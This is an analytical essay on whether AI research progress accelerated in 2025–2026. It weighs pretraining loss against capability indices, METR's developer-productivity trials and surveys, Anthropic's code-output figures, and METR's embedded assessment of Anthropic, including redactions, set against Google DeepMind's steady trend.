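o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are nearly identical. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower. A forecaster who tracked only the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that progress had almost stopped, but Epoch AI found that it sped up during that period.

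Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 was not explained by lower pretraining loss. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (52%) would have happened without any improvement in loss. The share may differ at the leading companies, and it was clearly much higher at OpenAI while its loss was flat.

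Kaplan also warns that a company can make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on any text containing that letter, however capable it was otherwise. Companies have little reason to do this now, but they would if they agreed to limit development by loss, and loss would then be less useful for forecasting. Kaplan still considers loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*).

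### Why the capability indices show no break

Reinforcement learning explains how capability can rise while loss stays flat. In 2026 the puzzle was instead why OpenAI's loss fell steeply with no matching change in broad capability indices. These indices include the ECI and the METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues used in their November update.

A rough calculation shows the size of the mismatch. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and AECI rose by 10 points. If AECI kept rising at that rate per unit of loss, OpenAI's models should have gained about 42 points in the nine months after February 2026. The usual trend of 16.6 points a year would add about 12. One pair of models is a weak basis for estimating the rate, and some of GPT-4.5's gain probably came from better post-training. But even a quarter of the extra 30 points would equal more than five months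 of progress at the usual rate.

In a note of 5 December that Techkoll describes, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR suggest an explanation. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Either skill can raise benchmark scores, and the ECI and MCI let models write as much as they need. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of output in 2024 and 2025, and more from better base models in 2026, so its scores could have risen steadily even though the source of the gains changed.

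The note offers only a hypothesis, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports. Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving old and new models the same small limit on output tokens. If it is right, scores should have risen slowly until early 2026 and much faster since. If these scores also show no acceleration, then either OpenAI's loss data are suspect or better prediction of code no longer helps much on benchmarks.

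If the hypothesis is right and better base models only made up for slower gains from reasoning, overall progress at OpenAI has not accelerated, no matter how steep its loss curve looks. But if companies now find new ways to improve reasoning on top of these stronger base models, both sources of progress could grow together, and the capability indices would rise faster in 2027.

### Telling acceleration from a catch-up

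If OpenAI's loss was about 0.76 in November 2026, the two explanations predict different readings, though some differences will take time to appear.

| Measure | Lasting acceleration | One-time catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's loss | Reaches 0.70 around April 2027 and about 0.59 by the end of that year | Flattens in 2027, and at the old rate does not reach 0.70 until 2029 |
| Loss at other companies | Falls faster even at companies that never paused | Falls faster only where a company had fallen behind |
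| Loss for a given amount of training compute | Keeps improving faster than before | Improves once, then returns to its old pace |
| ECI of the best models | Rises well above 16.6 points a year, or about 33 if the pace doubles | Stays near its trend while companies take turns in the lead |
| ECI of a single company | Speeds up again after its first doubling | Doubles its pace once, then rises in a straight line |
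| Scores with a fixed output allowance | Keep rising quickly after 2026 | Rise quickly in 2026, then slow down |
| WeirdML | Begins to speed up | Stays on its straight line |

A loss of 0.70 in April 2027 would not settle whether AI was speeding up research, because a company with spare chips and unused research could keep catching up for several more months. If loss kept falling at the same rate through the end of 2027, that would be much harder to explain as catching up. A flattening loss would also be ambiguous, because loss cannot fall below its unknown minimum and might level off even while AI was speeding up research.

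If the pace of AI progress doubled, the ECI should show it within about a year. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154 points, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. After six months at double the pace, the best models would be about eight points above the old trend, slightly more than the width of that interval. Several models from different companies above the trend would be better evidence than one. A 30% acceleration would add only five points in a year and might not be detectable in the index before 2028.

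## How much AI speeds up developers and researchers

Capability indices and pretraining loss describe the models. Forecasters also need to know the labour uplift, which depends on how people use those models. To measure it, researchers have to compare what people got done with AI to what the same people would have done without it, but they can observe only one of the two.

In a randomised trial, chance decides which people or tasks get AI, so those without it should be a fair comparison. Trials give the best evidence, but the people who rely on AI most refuse to take part, which lowers the estimated speedup. Surveys are cheap and can reach staff inside AI companies, but people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. Companies also count output, such as lines of merged code, but those counts rise when AI writes longer programs or does unneeded work.

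### The trial that found a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes METR's first trial, which covered AI tools available from February to June 2025. Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, but on artificial tasks such as writing a very basic web server. To test AI on real work, METR recruited 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

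Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When they could, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing more lines.

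Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

To find out why, Becker and colleagues examined 143 hours of screen recordings and tested 21 possible explanations. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six, while the other ten were unclear. Many of the likely causes were particular to the setting, where experts worked on code they already knew well, so the slowdown is a poor guide to what AI does for a research company in late 2026. The gap between what people believed and what METR measured is still a reason to distrust every survey since.

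### Why the follow-up estimate is probably too low

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR started in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
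|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

Both follow-up intervals include zero effect. But METR (2026) thinks the true speed-up was probably higher, because coding agents had become popular during 2025 and many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without them. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

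Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured speed-up. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 18.2 with AI, a speed-up of 2.1. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured speed-up falls to 1.1. Averaging the proportional savings on each task, instead of adding up the hours, gives 1.4 with the tenth task and 1.1 without it. METR thinks the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks were missing. I'd give that argument less weight if the missing tasks were the ones where AI saved the most time, as in this example.

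Some developers also worked on a second task while an agent finished the first, so they could not say how long either had taken. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that developers were probably benefiting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence of a large benefit, though developers in 2025 had also been sure that AI was helping them.

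### Speed and value

Even people who judge their own work accurately can give very different estimates of how much AI speeds them up, depending on which work they have in mind. A researcher might spend four hours a day coding and four in meetings, and code four times as fast with AI. That day's work would take 20 hours by hand, which suggests the researcher is 2.5 times as fast. But before AI, the researcher produced a quarter as much code in the same eight-hour day. Doing that smaller amount of work with AI would take five hours, which is only 1.6 times as fast. The two estimates differ because of the extra code, so the true gain depends on how much that code is worth.

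METR therefore asked about speed and value separately when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The respondents included 129 academics or PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, one of which was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would have to hire as a replacement. The median answers to those three questions were between 1.4 and 2.

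Respondents also estimated their value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. March 2025 was midway through METR's trial, which measured a slowdown. The trial's participants were a different group, but they believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it made them 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If the same error applied to a reported doubling in 2026, the true gain would be about 1.3 times. People may well have become better judges since then, so this only indicates how large the error could be.

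The sample also has problems. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

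Usage records avoid some of these problems of memory. In a February note, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, which implied time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on uplift because the judge usually guessed longer times than people did, and staff used the agent only where they expected it to help. Staff also used it for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which are nice to have but which they would have skipped without AI because they would have taken too long. In a small sample from one person, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

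### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has published several estimates by its staff of how much AI speeds up their work, and these have risen quickly. Early in 2026, the median estimate among 16 people who used Claude Opus 4.6 was about 2x, with individual answers from 1.3x to 8x. In March, the median in a poll of 130 people about Claude Mythos Preview was 4x. By autumn, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting about 12x.

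Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule much out. In its review of the company's risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the February survey of 16 people to judge whether the model could automate research. METR criticised the survey's framing, small sample and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low.

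In April, Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic had not published the question behind the fourfold figure. Greenblatt's own guess was about 1.55 times, and he thought well-informed employees would say something closer to 1.5 than to 4. He wrote that if he believed the uplift was truly fourfold, he would expect the Automated Coder in about 1.3 years instead of four.

The staff's answer may have been accurate for the work they were doing at the time. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors produced 5.8 times as much code per person as before. If they spent half their time coding and AI helped only with that, the same work would have taken 3.4 times as long without AI. That is close to the staff's answer, but the value of their work would have risen by less, for the same reason as in the example above.

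The autumn figure is the weakest evidence of the three, because nobody has published how many people gave it or what they were asked. Cotra thinks doubling the pace of progress takes a four- to ninefold uplift. The autumn figure is high enough to meet that, but an informal number from enthusiastic users is not enough on its own to establish that the uplift is really that large.

### How much more code Anthropic writes

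Code counts do not depend on anyone's memory. They have also grown faster than the staff's estimates.

| Period | Code per person, compared with the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5× |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8× |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8× |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Over 45× |

The last row is not fully comparable with the others. The first three rows count code per "active contributor", meaning anyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months, and Kwa gives their baseline as 2021 to 2024. The third-quarter figure, from Anthropic's amended securities filing, is the daily amount per engineer compared with the 2024 average alone, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

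The change of baseline probably doesn't explain the jump. If code per person was already rising before 2025, the 2024 average would be higher than the 2021 to 2024 average, making the new multiple smaller. Counting only engineers could raise the multiple if other staff now contribute code too, but this alone would turn 8 into 45 only if engineers were fewer than one in five contributors. Most of the rise is probably a real increase in the amount of code, more than fivefold in a single quarter. Researchers can hardly have become five times as productive in three months, so much of the new code must be far less valuable than the old.

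### From more code to more research

Kwa's estimate for the second quarter, that eight times as much code made researchers about √8 or 2.8 times as productive, assumed that coding had taken half of their time. It barely changed with his assumption about how well code substitutes for other work. That stability depends on the number eight, and the equations show why. Let g be how many times faster people code with AI, M how many times as much code they produce, U their uplift, and σ how well code substitutes for other work. If people divide their time sensibly,

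U = (½ × g^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

We can observe M but not g, so the estimate of U also depends on σ. Kwa shows that σ hardly affects the estimate when M is close to e², or about 7.4, but it matters a great deal when M is 45.

| How well code substitutes for other work (σ) | Uplift if code rises 8× | Uplift if code rises 45× |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 12.2 |

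The third-quarter figure is therefore compatible with any uplift from nearly fourfold to the twelvefold that staff report, even before correcting for worthless code. Anthropic could narrow the range by recording how its researchers spend their time. They would spend only 4% of it on coding in the top row, because coding had become so quick and other work held them back, and 96% in the bottom row.

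AI probably helps most with the least important code. In another version of the model, Kwa divided code into low-stakes and high-stakes work. If each had taken half of the coding time, an eightfold rise in code could mean that people wrote low-stakes code about 23 times as fast and high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast. The uplift would then be 2.5. But all of these estimates assume that AI helps only with code. If it also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the original uplift estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

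When AI makes code faster to write, people write more code of low value. If a program takes a twentieth of the time, it can be worth writing even if it is only a twentieth as valuable. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. His model accounts for some of this, but only if people stop when the next program is no longer worth the effort. They may not, since many find writing code with AI fun.

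One reader of Kwa's note pressed this objection, arguing that Kwa had assumed people use their time well and concluded that the code must be valuable, when someone else could start by doubting the code's value and conclude that people use their time badly. The same reader thought most of the new code was for products such as Claude Code. Such code may benefit Anthropic's business without speeding up research, and staff have a reason to write more of it when the company publicises the totals. Another reader, a software developer, wrote that good product ideas were now the bottleneck. His team could test more ideas than before, but found good ones about as often.

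Readers also thought AI might write 25% to 100% more lines than a person for the same function. Kwa doubts longer code explains much of the growth since late 2025, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code by then. One suggestion was to have AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code, then compare how much remained. Anthropic could run this comparison in an afternoon, and it would remove one of the larger uncertainties.

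Redwood Research guessed that even when AI writes 90% of the code, engineers might be less than twice as productive, because much of that code has little value. A reader objected that this would require a steep fall in the quality of the code Anthropic accepts, and that good companies hold developers responsible for what they submit. But code can be correct and well written and still add little to research, so careful review does not rule out Redwood's guess.

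### Measuring uplift without a willing control group

A trustworthy measurement would have to compare the value of the results people produce with and without AI, preferably as judged by managers or outside experts who do not know which results involved AI. As a reader of Redwood Research objected, asking what share of the work AI does, or how long this week's work would have taken without it, does not account for how AI changes which work people choose. Even people who worked ten times as fast without AI would write less code than people with AI do, and would spend the time on something else.

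Measuring the speedup from AI also requires a comparison group that people will agree to join. METR avoided this problem in its November pilot by giving everyone AI and assigning some participants an older model. Repeating this for each new model would produce a series of comparisons whose results could be multiplied. If three successive comparisons found speedups of 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8 times, the total speedup would be about 3.5 times. However, the errors would also multiply, and the first comparison would still need a group working without AI.

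Another approach is to recruit people who have not started using AI agents. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial in which 400 social scientists, chosen at random, got free access to Claude Code for two months. Over six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers, though six months is a short time to finish a paper. The trial measured the effect of offering the agent more than the effect of using it, since 42% of those offered it used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. People who had avoided coding agents until March 2026 may also differ a good deal from researchers at an AI company.

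The most convincing test for those researchers would be to take AI away from a few of them at random. METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. If the uplift is tenfold, each researcher without AI loses 90% of their output, so a company that removed it from 5% of researchers for a month would lose 4.5% of that month's research labour. That is less than 0.4% of a year's, which seems a small loss for measuring a number on which so many forecasts depend. The company would have to stop the researchers without AI from borrowing their colleagues' agents, and let everyone else run several agents at once, as they normally do. It would also have to wait some months before judging the results, because the value of a research project is rarely clear as soon as it ends.

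## Measurements made inside AI companies

Outsiders can test a company's models only after their release, and they see little of the staff, chips and methods behind them. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine much of this. METR's assessment is the best evidence that AI research has sped up, but Anthropic withheld from the public most of what persuaded METR, so readers have to take part of the assessment on trust.

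### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic, putting in the hours of two or three full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's own list of the data, quoted by Mowshowitz, also includes figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and its forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

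METR took no payment, although it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes the doubling as the judgement of most, but not all, of those who worked on the assessment.

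The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. Other analyses of the same scores gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which leaves fewer unsolved tasks to distinguish the newest models.

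Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and mean that 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. Their high scores would then have made progress before October 2025 look faster than it was, and 1.4 would be too low.

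### Whether one large model explains the break

In April 2026 a sceptic could attribute the whole acceleration to one model, Claude Mythos Preview. It scored about 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, equivalent to about five months of progress at the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only about one point above that trend. The estimated acceleration also depended on where the faster trend began. According to Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its new models, progress had sped up 1.86 times if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6. The second estimate was higher because the new trend line was then fitted to few data points besides Mythos.

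Later models' scores can help distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace. After a jump, scores should stay a fixed distance above the old trend line. The old trend was about 15 points a year and the new one is about 29, so a lasting change should widen the gap by about seven points every six months.

Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos, though he always doubted it. METR also had the scores of unreleased models, which keep moving further from the earlier trend. The newest of these models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card for a recent Haiku model.

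In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a faster slope fitted the scores quite well, but a jump alone did not. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if Mythos took ten weeks to start affecting research.

| Calculation | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026, faster trend from Opus 4.5 | 1.86× |
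| Anthropic, April 2026, faster trend from Opus 4.6 | 4.28× |
| Haiku system card, before the newest unreleased models | About 1.7× |
| METR, Anthropic's models only | 1.9× |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4× |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and then a new slope | 1.63× |
| dprkay, the same with a ten-week delay | 1.69× |

In another version, dprkay left out Mythos. The remaining recent models' scores rose even faster, by 34.8 points a year, so the acceleration does not depend on Mythos's own score. Mythos could still have caused it indirectly. The Opus models may have been catching up with Mythos by training on its outputs, a method called distillation. That catch-up could not last long, because a line rising by 34.8 points a year soon meets one rising by 27 to 29. Claude Opus 5.5 was already close to the Mythos line, so the next few Opus models should show whether the faster growth was more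 than a catch-up.

The unreleased models add less information than their number suggests. Two of them share dates with released models, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same models. The scores in each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace. That leaves only a few scores as evidence against a single jump, enough to make a jump alone unlikely but not enough to distinguish an acceleration of 1.6 from one of 1.9.

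### Separating AI's contribution from other causes

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This estimate compares Anthropic's actual progress with what it would have achieved in 2026 without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

Even with perfect information, the share of a speedup credited to AI would depend on the method of accounting. Suppose AI makes progress 1.6 times as fast and new staff make it 1.2 times as fast, for a combined 1.92 times. Without AI, the company would lose 0.72 of its 0.92 gain, or 78%. Without the new staff, it would lose 0.32, or 35%. The shares add up to 113% because each cause increases the effect of the other. If we started with neither and added AI first, we would credit AI with 0.6 of the gain, or 65%.

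If AI supplied 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues calculated. If the true acceleration was 1.4-fold and AI supplied half of it, AI alone made progress only 1.2 times as fast (1 + 0.5 × 0.4).

METR is most confident about ruling out training compute as the cause of the bend in the index. Steady exponential growth in compute should produce a straight line, so only faster growth could have bent it, and METR saw no such acceleration. But a steady trend over several years can still contain a jump. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have used as much compute as the long-run trend would predict, while the Opus models released after it used much less. That would explain why Mythos was so much better than Opus 4.7.

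Hiring can also explain an acceleration only if hiring itself has sped up. dprkay counts two mentions of hiring among the eleven researchers METR quotes, one of whom called it the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. If Anthropic's growth had risen from 1.5-fold to 2-fold, it would have had a third more researchers after a year than it otherwise would. Under Greenblatt's usual assumptions, a third more labour makes overall progress about 1.1 times as fast, which is roughly an eighth of the acceleration METR measured. A few exceptional researchers could have an outsized effect, but only an extraordinary change in hiring would double the pace.

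AI can also speed up progress by raising a company's revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI, and noted that more revenue means more money for compute. If Anthropic spends its income from coding agents on researchers and chips, AI has contributed to faster progress without doing any of the research. A forecaster who wants to know how quickly the company will progress should include this contribution, but it is little evidence of how well AI does research.

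New training methods are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Epoch AI measured a 90% acceleration on its own index when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning in 2024, when AI could do very little research. METR found an acceleration of the same size at Anthropic, but a near-doubling is not in itself a sign that AI is responsible.

In April, after interviewing the researchers behind Mythos, Anthropic also wrote that the advances it could identify were made without significant help from AI. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. On this account, people started the acceleration and AI has since come to drive most of it. A straight line fitted from October 2025 onwards would hide such a change. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only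 recently.

METR's guess of 80% could be right, but outsiders can't test it nearly as well as they can test the acceleration itself. At least one Anthropic researcher disagreed with the guess, or at least put more weight on a factor other than AI. METR describes that factor as the researcher's "favored interpretation" in its report, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

### The share of research that Claude leads

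Anthropic also directly measures how much of its research is done by AI. The share led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic had its own models rate the work on Epoch AI's scale.

A model may rate a similar model's work too leniently, as METR's analysis of its staff's coding transcripts suggested. But if the same model rated both months by the same rules, leniency would have inflated both figures, so it is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Anthropic could check the ratings by having researchers score a random sample of the work without seeing the model's scores.

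The share of work led by Claude rose almost too steeply to be a measure of automation in Kwa's sense. The ratio of Claude-led work to other work was below 1 to 99 in February and about 1 to 3 by August, at least a 35-fold increase in six months. In Kwa's model, the same kind of ratio would have grown only about 2.4-fold in that time, even at the fastest setting.

The rating scale could account for much of this difference. Suppose Claude can do every step of a hundred kinds of task except for one short step that they all share, so people lead all hundred. If the next model can do that step, Claude will lead all of them, but people will save only the short time they used to spend on it. The Claude-led share can therefore jump while labour uplift grows modestly. The share could also rise slowly as it nears 100%, if the last tasks are unlike the others.

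The dates also show that research led by Claude cannot have started the acceleration, because AECI had already been rising faster for about four months when Claude led less than 1% of the research. This fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. Claude could have helped in other ways, since it collaborated on a much larger share of the research than it led.

If AI-led research is now the main cause, most of its effect may not be visible yet. dprkay expects a fairly long delay before a better model speeds up progress, because researchers have to learn to use it and the next model takes time to train. Improvements to pretraining probably take three to six months longer to appear than improvements to later training. The work Claude led in August 2026 would then first show much of its effect in models released in early 2027, which should lie above even the new 29-point line.

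### The risk reports and the doubling threshold

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models, and METR reviewed the sections on automated research in both February and August. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk if it had considered only the evidence in the February report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

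METR also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. The company argued that its model could not fully automate research, but AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do that. METR recommended that Anthropic report more early-warning indicators. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic already relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not examine whether the company was right to leave this evidence out.

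Brinsa compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report on whether AI had doubled the pace of research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

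The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but gave readers a different impression. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

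In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold of doubled progress. METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress.

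Cotra and Anthropic may disagree less than it seems, because the measurements are too noisy to establish an exact doubling. If we treat METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as an approximate probability range around 1.9, the chance that the true figure is above two is about 40%. The different ways of analysing the data make that figure even less certain. Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so it can act before the data show whether a doubling has occurred.

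### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed the pace | METR, using company data | The company itself |
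| Internal capability index | Rising 1.9 times as fast as before | Rising steadily, with the latest model above trend |
| Code that AI writes | Over 90% of contributions in September | Most production code |
| Work without human involvement | None of its AI R&D | About 12% of code changes |
| Explanation for recent gains | About 80% of the acceleration due to AI (METR's guess) | More compute and organisational investment |

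Google reports a larger share of work done without people than Anthropic does, partly because it counts routine code changes, which are much easier to automate than the research tasks Anthropic counts. The companies' capability indices are more alike, so it is harder to attribute their different slopes to differences in measurement. But the indices still use different benchmarks, and outsiders cannot test either company's models on the other's index.

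The companies may also be at different stages. In April, Anthropic also had one model well above its trend and credited people with the improvement. It became clear only with later models that its progress had continued at a faster pace. Google was in a similar position in October, so its next few models will be better evidence of whether its progress has sped up than its explanation of Argon.

AI may also have helped Google's researchers less, since a company whose models are weaker at programming should get less help from them with research. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), a DeepMind employee who had worked on training models said that Google had not prioritised agentic coding while it defended its search business against ChatGPT. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, reports that Argon entered the Artificial Analysis index,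 a public ranking of models, in ninth place.

On 29 November The News International published *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, based on an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu. He called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His statement and the October report can both be true, although they seem to conflict. He may have been describing newer models. Even if he wasn't, research keeps getting harder, so a steady pace takes more effort every year. If AI supplied most of the extra effort, it would be a major factor in Google's gains even though the trend stayed straight, because the trend would have bent downwards without it.

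A company can release models more often without making faster progress. If it releases them twice as often but each improves half as much, its pace of progress stays the same. Argon became generally available on 13 October, earlier than FutureSearch had thought at all likely, but it ranked ninth.

The companies probably differ, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents earlier and METR's estimate falls when it includes other developers. But the gap in their progress may well be smaller than the gap between a doubling and no speed-up. An outside evaluator could check this by scoring both companies' released and unreleased models on the same private benchmarks.

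### Judging evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic's stated reason for removing most of the key evidence, which METR quotes, was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A table in the report lists what METR saw but could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

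Data on how quickly Anthropic's algorithms improved would help most in identifying the cause of the acceleration, because readers could compare that rate with the growth in the company's staff and compute. Without those data, readers can partly check the acceleration from published scores, but they mostly have to accept METR's judgement of its cause.

Mowshowitz reads the redactions as a sign that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true of the case that an acceleration occurred. It is less convincing for how much of the acceleration AI caused, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and one researcher favoured a redacted explanation other than AI.

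If Anthropic wanted to mislead readers, it is hard to guess in which direction. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster progress. But its chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down, and a doubled pace would add to the pressure on Anthropic itself. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, but it criticised them anyway, which makes it somewhat more credible.

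The August risk report is the only case where outsiders know something about both the public and private versions. Anthropic's public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate but made the acceleration sound smaller than its own central estimate did. That wording was consistent with a factor of 1.97. One case doesn't establish a pattern, but it suggests reading such statements literally and asking what they don't rule out.

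*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many forecasters revised their dates after METR's report. A large revision is reasonable for someone who had assumed that AI was barely affecting the pace, because METR's estimates of 1.9 and 1.4 both imply a substantial acceleration. Some analyses of the scores, however, give as little as 1.1. It is less reasonable to treat 1.7 as a measured value for AI's own effect. Given what is public, anything from about 1.2 to 1.8 seems plausible. The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss does little to narrow that range, since larger training runs could account for it.

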